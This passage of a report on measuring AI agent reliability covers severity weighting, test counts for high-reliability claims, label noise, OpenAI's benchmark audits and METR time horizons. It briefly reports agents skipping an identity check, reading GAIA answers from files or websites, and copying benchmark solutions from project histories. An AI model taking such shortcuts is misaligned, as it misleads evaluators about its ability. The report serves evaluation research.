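Evaluators face a similar choice when an agent asks for help. Suppose an agent completes 960 of 1,000 jobs correctly, hands 35 over to a person and gets 5 wrong. Its success rate is 96% if handovers count as failures and 99.5% if they don't. A company might reasonably accept handovers, but its claim should then state how many are allowed, since an agent that handed over every job would never fail.

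An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so nothing goes wrong. A test that checked only the final state of the booking database would record a success, although the same shortcut would let in anyone who guessed a reference. Hsu and colleagues go further and count attempts. In their example, a coding agent fails the test if it attempts a catastrophic action, even if other software blocks it.

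### Recording severity

Rabanser and colleagues have a language model rate the severity of each error from 0 to 10, then convert the ratings to low, medium or high. Their instructions to the model describe ratings of 6 to 8 as high and give the exposure of personal data as an example. But the conversion treats ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with half the maximum weight. Readers who see only the final score can't tell that a leak of personal data counts half as much as a deleted database. An evaluator who uses severity levels should therefore publish an example of each.

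Hsu and colleagues instead classify the actions an agent can take, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Their twelve classes begin with reading data and drafting text for a person. Moving money and making regulatory filings come near the end, followed by changing access rights and creating other agents. An institution lists which classes of action the agent may and may not take. It also sets pass-or-fail conditions, such as "no fabricated facts", and a good average can't make up for failing one. The final clause of the one-sentence claim has the same purpose, and a company can repeat it with a separate limit for each kind of harm.

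### Twelve measures besides the success rate

Rabanser and colleagues call an agent's success rate its "accuracy" and use "reliability" for other aspects of its behaviour. They divide these into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failures, and safety. Each of their twelve measures ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
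|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in their mix of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in their sequence of actions |
| Consistency | Resources | *e*^(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
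| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Instructions | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
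| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher stated confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity on tasks with a violation |

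The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The Brier score alone represents predictability. If an agent states 90% confidence and then fails, it loses 0.81 on that task, compared with 0.01 if it succeeds.

The researchers corrected the outcome formula in the final version of their paper. The preprint's formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the runs disagreed, including a task with four successes in five runs, which now scores 0.36. Earlier reports of outcome consistency between 30% and 75% used the old formula.

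The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used a subset of GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also used τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline, but kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also tested each agent with reworded instructions, altered formats and simulated faults in a fifth of its tool calls.

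Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid progress in capability. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The two scores nonetheless rise together. Across the 15 agents, their correlation is 0.92, and 10 extra percentage points of accuracy go with about 0.026 more reliability. Whether this counts as slow depends partly on the scale. Reliability doesn't lag far behind accuracy when both are measured by their distance from a perfect score. Between the least accurate agent and the one with the highest reliability score, the share of failed tasks falls from 83% to 25%, a reduction of 70%, and the gap between the reliability score and 1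 falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a reduction of 58%.

Most of the improvement is in predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84 on the tracker. This measure partly depends on accuracy, because an agent that always reports complete certainty gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Consistency varies much less, from 0.69 to 0.84. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than most of the others, because an agent that nearly always fails has consistent outcomes.

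Stated confidence is often a poor guide to which runs need checking. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but for many of them, stated confidence still doesn't separate failed runs from successful ones. On τ-bench, selecting the runs with the highest stated confidence worked no better than selecting at random for most models. It worked modestly better only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

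Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work agents do and that other agent software could give different results. They call their choice of measures subjective and note that a language model's judgements of safety may be unreliable. Where they could, they turned off the random variation in the models' output, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. When they audited their setup, they found that agents could get GAIA's answers, in some cases by reading an input file or visiting websites that hosted the answers, and they blocked these routes.

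None of the twelve measures bounds how often an agent fails. The τ-bench results, from five runs of each of 26 tasks, are also too few to support a claim of 99% reliability or more. The measures are better suited to diagnosing why an agent fails, or to choosing between two agents with similar success rates.

### How high the reliability level should be

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an essay about their preprint, argue that the way autonomous agents fail in high-stakes work matters until their success rate reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach that rate. They expect each tenfold reduction in the failure rate to be about as hard as the previous one, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

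METR's January note gives a lower figure, saying that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wrote soon after METR's original paper that real tasks often require 95% or more, but that the right general level was unclear. None of these sources derives its figure from the consequences of failure.

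A company can calculate its own. Suppose a person does a job for $42, an agent does it for $2, and nobody checks the result. The agent saves $40 per job, so it is worth using if its failures cost less than $40 per job on average. If one failure costs $4,000, the agent can fail on at most 1% of jobs:

highest acceptable failure rate = saving per job ÷ cost of a failure = 40 / 4,000 = 1%

By the same formula, a 95% requirement fits work in which a failure costs 20 times what the agent saves on a job, and a 98% requirement fits a ratio of 50. Requirements of 99.9% to 99.999% fit ratios of 1,000 to 100,000, which are plausible for an agent that controls an industrial plant but not for one that drafts emails. The different figures can therefore each be right for some kind of work. The formula assumes that the company can absorb an occasional loss, and a company that can't would need a higher requirement.

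Checking the agent's work lowers the required success rate. Suppose a reviewer spends $10 on each job and catches 90% of failures, and a person then redoes those jobs for $42. The saving is now $30 per job. An average failure costs 0.9 × $42 + 0.1 × $4,000, or about $438, so the agent can fail on up to 6.9% of jobs, and the required success rate drops from 99% to about 93%. Rabanser and colleagues likewise write that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. They think human review allowed coding assistants to spread despite their imperfect reliability.

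The calculation depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only half, the required success rate goes back up to about 98.5%. Hsu and colleagues cite research showing that people who supervise a competent automated system become slow and inattentive. They ask institutions to record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest inserting harmless but incorrect proposals to see how many the reviewers catch. A company that relies on review to justify a lower reliability level needs this evidence as well as a test of the agent.

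People also fail, even at tasks that should be easy for them. GAIA's designers chose questions that are conceptually simple for humans, and Rabanser and colleagues put human accuracy on them at typically above 90%, which still allows a failure rate of several per cent. Epoch AI points out that the professionals in METR's original study succeeded on nearly all four-second tasks but on only about half of one-hour tasks. It warns against taking the second figure at face value, because many of those people lacked the right expertise or gave up out of boredom, and their pay encouraged quick guesses. A fairer comparison would use specialists who were told to keep checking until they were confident of the result.

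The calculation should also include human failures. If the person in the unchecked example makes a $4,000 mistake on 2% of jobs, the company already loses an average of $80 per job to mistakes. The agent can then fail on up to 3% of jobs before it costs more than the person, so the required success rate falls from 99% to 97%.

### What current publications report

METR's time horizons, Princeton's tracker and the proposal for financial services each fill some of the blanks in the claim:

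| Blank | METR | Princeton | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 228 tasks, mostly in software and research | 165 general questions and 26 airline requests | One kind of work at one institution, with exclusions |
| Agent | Named model in METR's test software | Named model with one set of software per benchmark | Model, software, tools, access rights and date |
| Failure | Score below the task's cut-off, or cheating | Wrong answer or wrong final database | Set by the institution, including some blocked attempts |
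| Severity | Not recorded | Three weights | Twelve classes of action and pass-or-fail conditions |
| Reliability level | 50% and 80% | None; average scores | Left open |
| Confidence level | 95% | About 68% (one standard error either way) | Left open |

METR reverses the sentence by fixing the success rate and measuring the task length. Its confidence intervals are wide even at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January note, the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought" that served as a check on the main result.

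Hsu and colleagues describe the agent and its work in the most detail but leave out the numbers. Their worked examples require the agent to recognise out-of-scope requests at a rate "above the mandatory threshold", but don't specify the threshold. They list the number of runs as an open research question. A bank could complete their money-laundering claim by adding, for example, that with 95% confidence the agent recommends the right decision on at least 98% of alerts and invents a fact in at most 1% of its reports.

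Unless a reliability claim specifies the number of test runs, even a strict condition, such as never inventing a fact, can be easy to pass. An agent that invents a fact in 2% of its reports has a 67% chance of getting through 20 test runs without doing so, but less than a 2% chance of getting through 200.

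## How many tests a high reliability claim needs

The simplest way to calculate how many tests a claim needs is to assume that the evaluator draws tasks at random from the population the claim covers, runs the agent once on each, and gets independent outcomes. Real outcomes are often correlated, so the resulting numbers of tests are minimums.

If an agent fails each run with probability *q*, it passes *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 1% of the time passes 100 in a row about 37% of the time, so 100 straight successes are weak evidence that an agent does better than that. For 95% confidence, the evaluator needs so many successes that an agent with a failure rate of *q* would achieve them only 5% of the time:

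(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 1%, *n* is 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 successes and no failures to claim 99% reliability. Wilks's method gives the same number for aircraft materials because it uses the same equation. Claiming 95% reliability takes 59 successes, 99.9% takes 2,995 and 99.99% takes 29,956. Reducing the claimed failure rate tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes far fewer extra tests, since a claim of 99% reliability then needs 459 successes instead of 299.

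Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* successes and no failures is about 3/*n*, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 successes, the bound is 0.3%. The rule is slightly too cautious for small tests. With 20 successes, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

A good agent can easily fail to meet such a strict standard. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests, and even a 99.9% agent has a 74% chance. One failure means that 299 tests were too few to support the claim of 99% reliability, but it doesn't show that the agent is less than 99% reliable.

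### When the agent fails some tests

The exact method for tests with failures is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. If the agent fails *k* of *n* tests, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. For one failure in 300 tests, the evaluator solves this equation for *q*:

(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰ + 300*q*(1 − *q*)²⁹⁹ = 0.05

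The first term is the probability of no failures and the second is the probability of exactly one. The solution is 1.57%, almost five times the observed failure rate of 0.33%.

| Failures | Tests needed for 95% reliability | For 99% | For 99.9% | Upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 | 0.47% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 | 0.77% |

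A good agent is more likely to qualify if it takes more tests and is allowed a few failures. The 99.9% agent has a 92% chance of failing at most one of 473 tests, and a 99% chance of failing at most three of 773.

The evaluator has to choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 tests, sees one failure, and adds 174 more to reach the 473 in the table. An agent can then pass with no failures in the first 299 tests or with one failure there and none in the next 174. For an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1%, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. An evaluator who wants the option of adding tests has to use stricter limits at each stage.

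### Why ordinary error bars fail near 100%

Researchers who report error bars for language models usually base them on the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. If *p* is the observed success rate, the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If an agent passes 100 of 100 tests, *p* is 1 and the interval has no width, which implies certainty that the agent never fails. If it passes 98, the interval extends from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%.

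Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often these intervals are wrong. They simulated models with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, generated test results for each, and counted how many intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, only 92.5% of the 95% intervals did. This average understates the problem for highly reliable agents, because it includes many middling success rates, for which the formula works well. For an agent with a true success rate of 99%, the interval from 100 tests misses the true rate about 37% of the time, almost always because the agent has passed every test. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, has the same problem, because resampling 100 successes can only produce successes.

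Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary, a fair objection when the aim is to describe a model's performance. But for claims near 100%, the Wilson lower bound is slightly too high. Under its one-sided version, 268 straight successes would be enough to claim 99% reliability, yet an agent just short of 99% would achieve that run 6.8% of the time. Clopper-Pearson bounds always have at least the stated confidence, so they are the better choice when the burden of proof is on whoever makes the claim.

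### How much a prior decides

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how likely each success rate was before the tests. The evaluator then combines the prior with the test results to calculate the probability that the agent's success rate is at least 99%.

Evaluators often use a beta distribution as the prior because it is easy to update. After *s* successes and *f* failures, a beta(*a*, *b*) prior becomes beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*). When *b* is 1 and the agent passes all *n* tests, the probability that its success rate is at least *R* is

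1 − *R*^(*a* + *n*)

The uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally likely, is beta(1, 1). After 100 successes with no failures, the probability that the agent is at least 99% reliable is 1 − 0.99¹⁰¹, or 64%. That probability reaches 95% after 298 successes, one fewer than the zero-failure rule requires. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors because they want the benchmark results alone to determine the error bars.

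Other priors give very different answers when the agent has passed every test:

| Prior | Probability of at least 99% reliability before testing | After 100 successes | Successes needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, beta(1, 1) | 1% | 64% | 298 |
| Average success rate of 95%, beta(19, 1) | 17% | 70% | 280 |
| Average success rate of 99.5%, beta(199, 1) | 86% | 95% | 100 |
| 50% chance that the agent never fails, otherwise uniform | 50.5% | 99.6% | 16 |

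The last row might describe a developer who thinks that the agent is either perfect or could have any success rate. A perfect agent is certain to pass 100 tests, whereas an agent with a success rate drawn from the uniform distribution has an average chance of 1 in 101. After 100 successes, the developer should therefore think perfection 101 times as likely as the alternative. This developer needs only 16 successes in a row to be 95% sure of at least 99% reliability, although an agent that fails 5% of the time would pass 16 straight tests 44% of the time. The tests don't have to rule out such agents because the prior already gives them little weight.

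If the agent fails one of 100 tests, it can't be perfect, and the developer's probability that it is at least 99% reliable drops to 27%, the same as with a uniform prior. Until there is a failure, the results can't show which of the priors was reasonable. An evaluator who makes a Bayesian claim from a perfect score should therefore publish the prior and repeat the calculation with a more pessimistic one.

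### METR's conditions for 99% horizons

In its January note, METR wrote that measuring 99% time horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. METR doesn't derive this figure, but it matches the 299 successes that the zero-failure rule requires. If each band covered a doubling of task length, ten bands would cover tasks from one minute to about 17 hours and need about 3,000 tasks. METR's current suite has 228 tasks.

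Even 300 tasks per band would locate the horizon only roughly. At the task length where an agent's success rate is 99%, it should fail about 3 of 300 tasks. With three failures, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 97.4% and the 95% upper bound is 99.7%.

METR asks for diverse tasks because evaluators could otherwise miss the kind that causes trouble in real use. Suppose an agent always fails on scanned documents, which make up 2% of a company's jobs. A random sample of 300 jobs would have only a 0.2% chance of including none of them. But if the people who write the tests never think of scanned documents, the agent can pass any number of tests and still fail on 2% of real jobs.

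METR's other condition is far less than 1% label noise, meaning tests that give the wrong result because the task or its scorer is faulty. If 2% of tasks are broken and reject all correct work, an agent that succeeds on 99% of valid tasks has an expected score of

0.98 × 0.99 = 97.0%

The model's failure rate appears to be three times its true value. METR points out that every model's 99% horizon would then be zero. No model could score above 98% even on the shortest tasks, so none would reach 99% at any task length.

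Even less noise than that can spoil a zero-failure test. If 1% of tasks are broken, a flawless agent has only a 5% chance of passing 299 of them. It has a 90% chance only if no more than about one task in 2,800 is broken. An evaluator could instead subtract the noise from the failure rate, but would have to know the noise very precisely. If 3% of runs fail and the evaluator knows only that between 1% and 3% of tasks are broken, the agent's own failure rate could be anything from zero to about 2%.

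### Checking only the failures

Evaluators naturally look for broken tasks among the failures. If they don't also check the passes, their corrections can only raise the score, because they miss the cases where scorers accepted wrong work.

Suppose an agent completes 970 of 1,000 tasks correctly. The scorer rejects 15 of the correct results and accepts 15 of the 30 wrong ones. These errors cancel, so the agent scores 97%, its true success rate. An evaluator then reviews the 30 recorded failures and changes the 15 that were correct to successes. The score rises to 98.5%, so the agent appears to fail half as often as it does. Removing those 15 tasks from the test would have almost the same effect.

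To avoid this bias, the evaluator can also check a random sample of the recorded successes. Under the zero-failure rule, the evaluator has to check 299 of them and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all recorded successes are false.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

In 2026, OpenAI audited two of the most widely used coding benchmarks and found far too much label noise to support a 99% reliability claim. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Given a description of a bug or missing feature, a model has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. Three software engineers had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

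OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

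About 82 problems are faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 problems are all sound. A flawless programmer who didn't know the hidden requirements might therefore have scored about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%.

But some models had information about the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to release notes that described the parameter the hidden tests would check. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from training. The benchmark's errors could therefore raise scores as well as lower them. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so its figures don't show how often the tests accepted wrong solutions to the easier ones. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a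 newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated filter selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classified 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers classified 249 (34.1%). In some tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little and could accept an incomplete solution. The engineers put these tasks at 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents put them at 4.1%. Both shares exceed the 1% of failures that a 99% reliability claim allows.

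The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks. Some of those solutions may have been correct, but we can't tell how many from the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

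Both benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one specific change, and OpenAI considers this a main cause of the faults. Tasks that experts write specifically for evaluation may have fewer faults. The short tasks that matter most for 99% horizons should also be easier to check, although METR says in its note that its own shortest tasks are lower in quality than some easy public benchmarks. But the faults in the first audit were in problems that had passed a review by three engineers, so evaluators can't assume that such a review keeps label noise below 1%.

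### What testing alone cannot establish

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test software for aircraft and similar systems. It assumes a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. At that rate, a single computer would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 computers running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. To support the requirement with 95% confidence, the 10,000 computers would have to run without failure for three times as long.

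Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they fix bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

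The argument is much weaker for software that handles fewer inputs. The 1.1 million years apply to a flight computer that processes ten inputs per second. Butler and Finelli calculated 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second each. AI agents are closer to this case, because a company may give an agent only a few jobs a day and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Testing can therefore support a 99.9% claim per job. At $10 per run, the 2,995 runs would cost about $30,000, but a 99.999% claim would need about 300,000 runs and cost $3 million. Scoring the results may cost more than producing them because, as Butler and Finelli note, checking whether an output is correct often takes much longer than running the program.

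*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take about 4 million miles without an injury.

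Measuring a failure rate takes far more testing than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would require observing (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The number of failures required is 96 however rare the failure is. Measuring an agent's failure rate of about 1% with the same precision therefore takes around 9,600 runs, instead of the 299 that could show it is no more than 1%.

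In an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a developer could show, before mass use began, that the cars were safe. Likewise, a popular AI agent may complete more jobs in its first week of use than in all its tests, but by then its failures affect users.

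Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made a Bayesian version of the argument, asking how much a period without accidents should change what engineers already believed. For an airliner that must have fewer than one accident per billion hours, Strigini recalls, the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to their confidence. Suppose engineers want to know whether an aircraft has one accident or a hundred per billion hours. A thousand hours without an accident is almost certain at either rate, so it favours the safer rate by a factor of only 1.0001.

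### When other evidence can support a claim

The usual reply is that nobody has to rely on operating experience alone. Strigini himself considers it more realistic to include evidence from before a system enters use, because no developer would build a car without taking many precautions. But he says that confidence after safe operation still depends heavily on how much confidence there was before. In slides for a June 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025) wrote that stating the argument formally can expose an outlandish claim, and that engineers may be able to prove a more modest version once they collect the evidence it needs.

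In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Those who only follow a standard may therefore miss opportunities to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety systems, similarly recommends statistical testing but recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

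For an AI agent, the other evidence might be the record of an earlier version. Suppose the earlier version passed all 600 of its tests, and a company wants to be 95% sure that the new version is at least 99% reliable. If the company starts from a uniform prior and ignores the old record, it needs 298 new successes. It might instead count each old success as a quarter of a new one, because the model has changed but the tools and the work have not. The old record then counts as 150 successes, the prior becomes beta(151, 1), and the company needs only 148 new ones. If it counts each old success as half a new one, it needs no new tests at all. The company therefore has to justify the weight it chooses, for example by checking how well the results of earlier versions predicted those of their successors.

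## Estimating 80%, 95% and 99% time horizons from a success curve

METR's task suite is too small to measure a 99% success rate separately at each task length, so a 99% horizon has to come from a formula fitted to the results at all lengths. The choice of formula affects the 95% and 99% horizons much more than the 80% horizon.

### METR's formula

METR assumes that success rates follow a logistic curve. If *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *b* is the slope of the curve, the agent succeeds on a task of human time *t* with probability

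*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The success rate *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope *b* determines how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h*/*t*)^*b*, so halving the length of a task doubles the agent's odds if the slope is 1, but raises them by only about half if the slope is 0.6.

METR fits *h* and *b* for an agent by finding the two values that make the agent's results most probable, given how long each task takes humans. Each success adds ln(*p*) to a candidate curve's score and each failure adds ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success that the curve gives for that task. The curve with the highest score is the best fit. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

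The horizon at any other reliability level follows by solving the formula for *t*:

1/*p* − 1 = (*t*/*h*)^*b*, so *t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

The term 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4 at 80%, 1/19 at 95% and 1/99 at 99%. With a slope of 1, the horizons at these levels are therefore 4, 19 and 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A smaller slope widens the gaps. Kwa and colleagues originally found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes from 1 down to 0.77.

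### The latest 50% and 80% horizons

The most recent figures are in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success level. He also reports that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

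The latest 80% time horizon is for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart on 8 May 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at about 4 hours. If the model's 50% horizon is four to six times longer, it is between 16 and 24 hours. METR also warned on 8 May that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Naam criticises readers who apply these figures to ordinary work. He calculates 80% horizons for AI models of around 9 minutes on Google's internal work and 16 minutes on OpenAI's, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's figures are hours rather than minutes partly because it times people who don't know the project. Naam cites an estimate that these people take up to ten times longer as a result, which would not explain the whole difference.

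Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, is a better example for calculations because METR has published much more detail about its curve. A March 2026 note for METR gives the model's 50% horizon as 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes) and its 80% horizon as 76 minutes. The 80% figure includes a correction that raised it by 9%, from about 70 minutes.

### From 80% to 99% for Claude Opus 4.6

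The two horizons determine the slope:

*b* = ln(4) / ln(719/70) = 0.595

The formula gives a 95% horizon of 719 × (1/19)^(1/0.595), or about 5 minutes. The 99% horizon is about 19 seconds, and the 99.9% horizon is 0.4 seconds, which is shorter than any task in the suite.

A 19-second horizon doesn't mean that someone can safely give the agent 19-second pieces of a real project. At that length, METR's suite contains only single-step questions, which don't require the agent to explore files, run anything or recover from a mistake. Kwa and colleagues found that the logistic curve fits fairly well overall, but that success rates jump at the boundary between these questions and the tasks of a minute or more. The formula puts both kinds of task on one smooth curve, so the 99% horizon it gives doesn't show that the agent can do any multi-step work with 99% reliability.

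The 99% horizon also changes much more than the 50% and 80% horizons it is calculated from. Under the logistic formula, doubling the 80% horizon while the 50% horizon stays the same makes the 99% horizon ten times longer, and doubling the 50% horizon while the 80% horizon stays the same shrinks it to a fifth. An agent that got better at day-long tasks and no worse at hour-long ones would therefore appear to have become less reliable on short tasks, even if nobody had tested it on any.

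### Other curves through the same points

An analyst can fit curves other than the logistic to the results. The Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts, also has two parameters and can pass through the same 50% and 80% points. The Cauchy curve can too, but it approaches 100% much more slowly as tasks get shorter. The exponential curve, which describes an agent with a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, has only one parameter, so the 50% point determines the rest of the curve.

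| Curve | Success probability | Fitted value | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*) | *b* = 0.595 | 70 min | 5.1 min | 19 seconds |
| Weibull | 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*) | *k* = 0.487 | 70 min | 3.4 min | 7 seconds |
| Cauchy | 1/2 + arctan(*c* × ln(*h*/*t*))/π | *c* = 0.591 | 70 min | 1 second | Practically zero |
| Exponential | 2^(−*t*/*h*) | None | 3 h 51 min | 53 min | 10 min |

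All four curves have a 50% horizon of 719 minutes. The first three also agree exactly at 80%, but at 95% their horizons range from one second to five minutes. Results near 50% and 80% therefore can't show which of the three is right at 95%.

The results count against the exponential curve. Its 50% horizon is always 3.1 times its 80% horizon, whereas METR's fits have given ratios of four to six for earlier models and about ten for Opus 4.6. An analyst who took the published 50% horizon and assumed constant risk would get a 99% horizon of 10 minutes, more than 30 times the logistic figure.

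### Why failures on easy tasks move every horizon

METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons it publishes from the same success curve. Two parameters determine the whole curve, so a result at any task length can change the horizon at every reliability level. For example, METR explained in its January note that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent does better on tasks it completes only 20% of the time.

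Failures on very easy tasks affect the fit most because the penalty for a failure grows with the predicted success rate. A failure adds 0.69 to the penalty if the predicted success rate was 50%, and 6.9 if it was 99.9%. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on short tasks, so it incurs a large penalty when an agent occasionally fails a trivial one. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, with lower predicted success rates on short tasks and higher ones on long tasks.

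An experiment in METR's March note shows the size of this effect. The analyst changed every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and fitted the curve again. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. If the 80% horizon were exactly 2 hours, the new curve would have a slope of 0.92 and a 99% horizon of nearly 4 minutes, more than ten times the original figure. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore make an agent look better at long tasks and worse at short ones than it is.

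Long tasks also affect the estimates, because the suite has so few. The descriptions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. When METR left these 34 out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. The 80% horizon fell from about 70 minutes to 51. But the curve also became steeper, so the 99% horizon calculated from it would be about 22 seconds, slightly longer than before. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model's high scores are legitimate.

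### METR's regularization error

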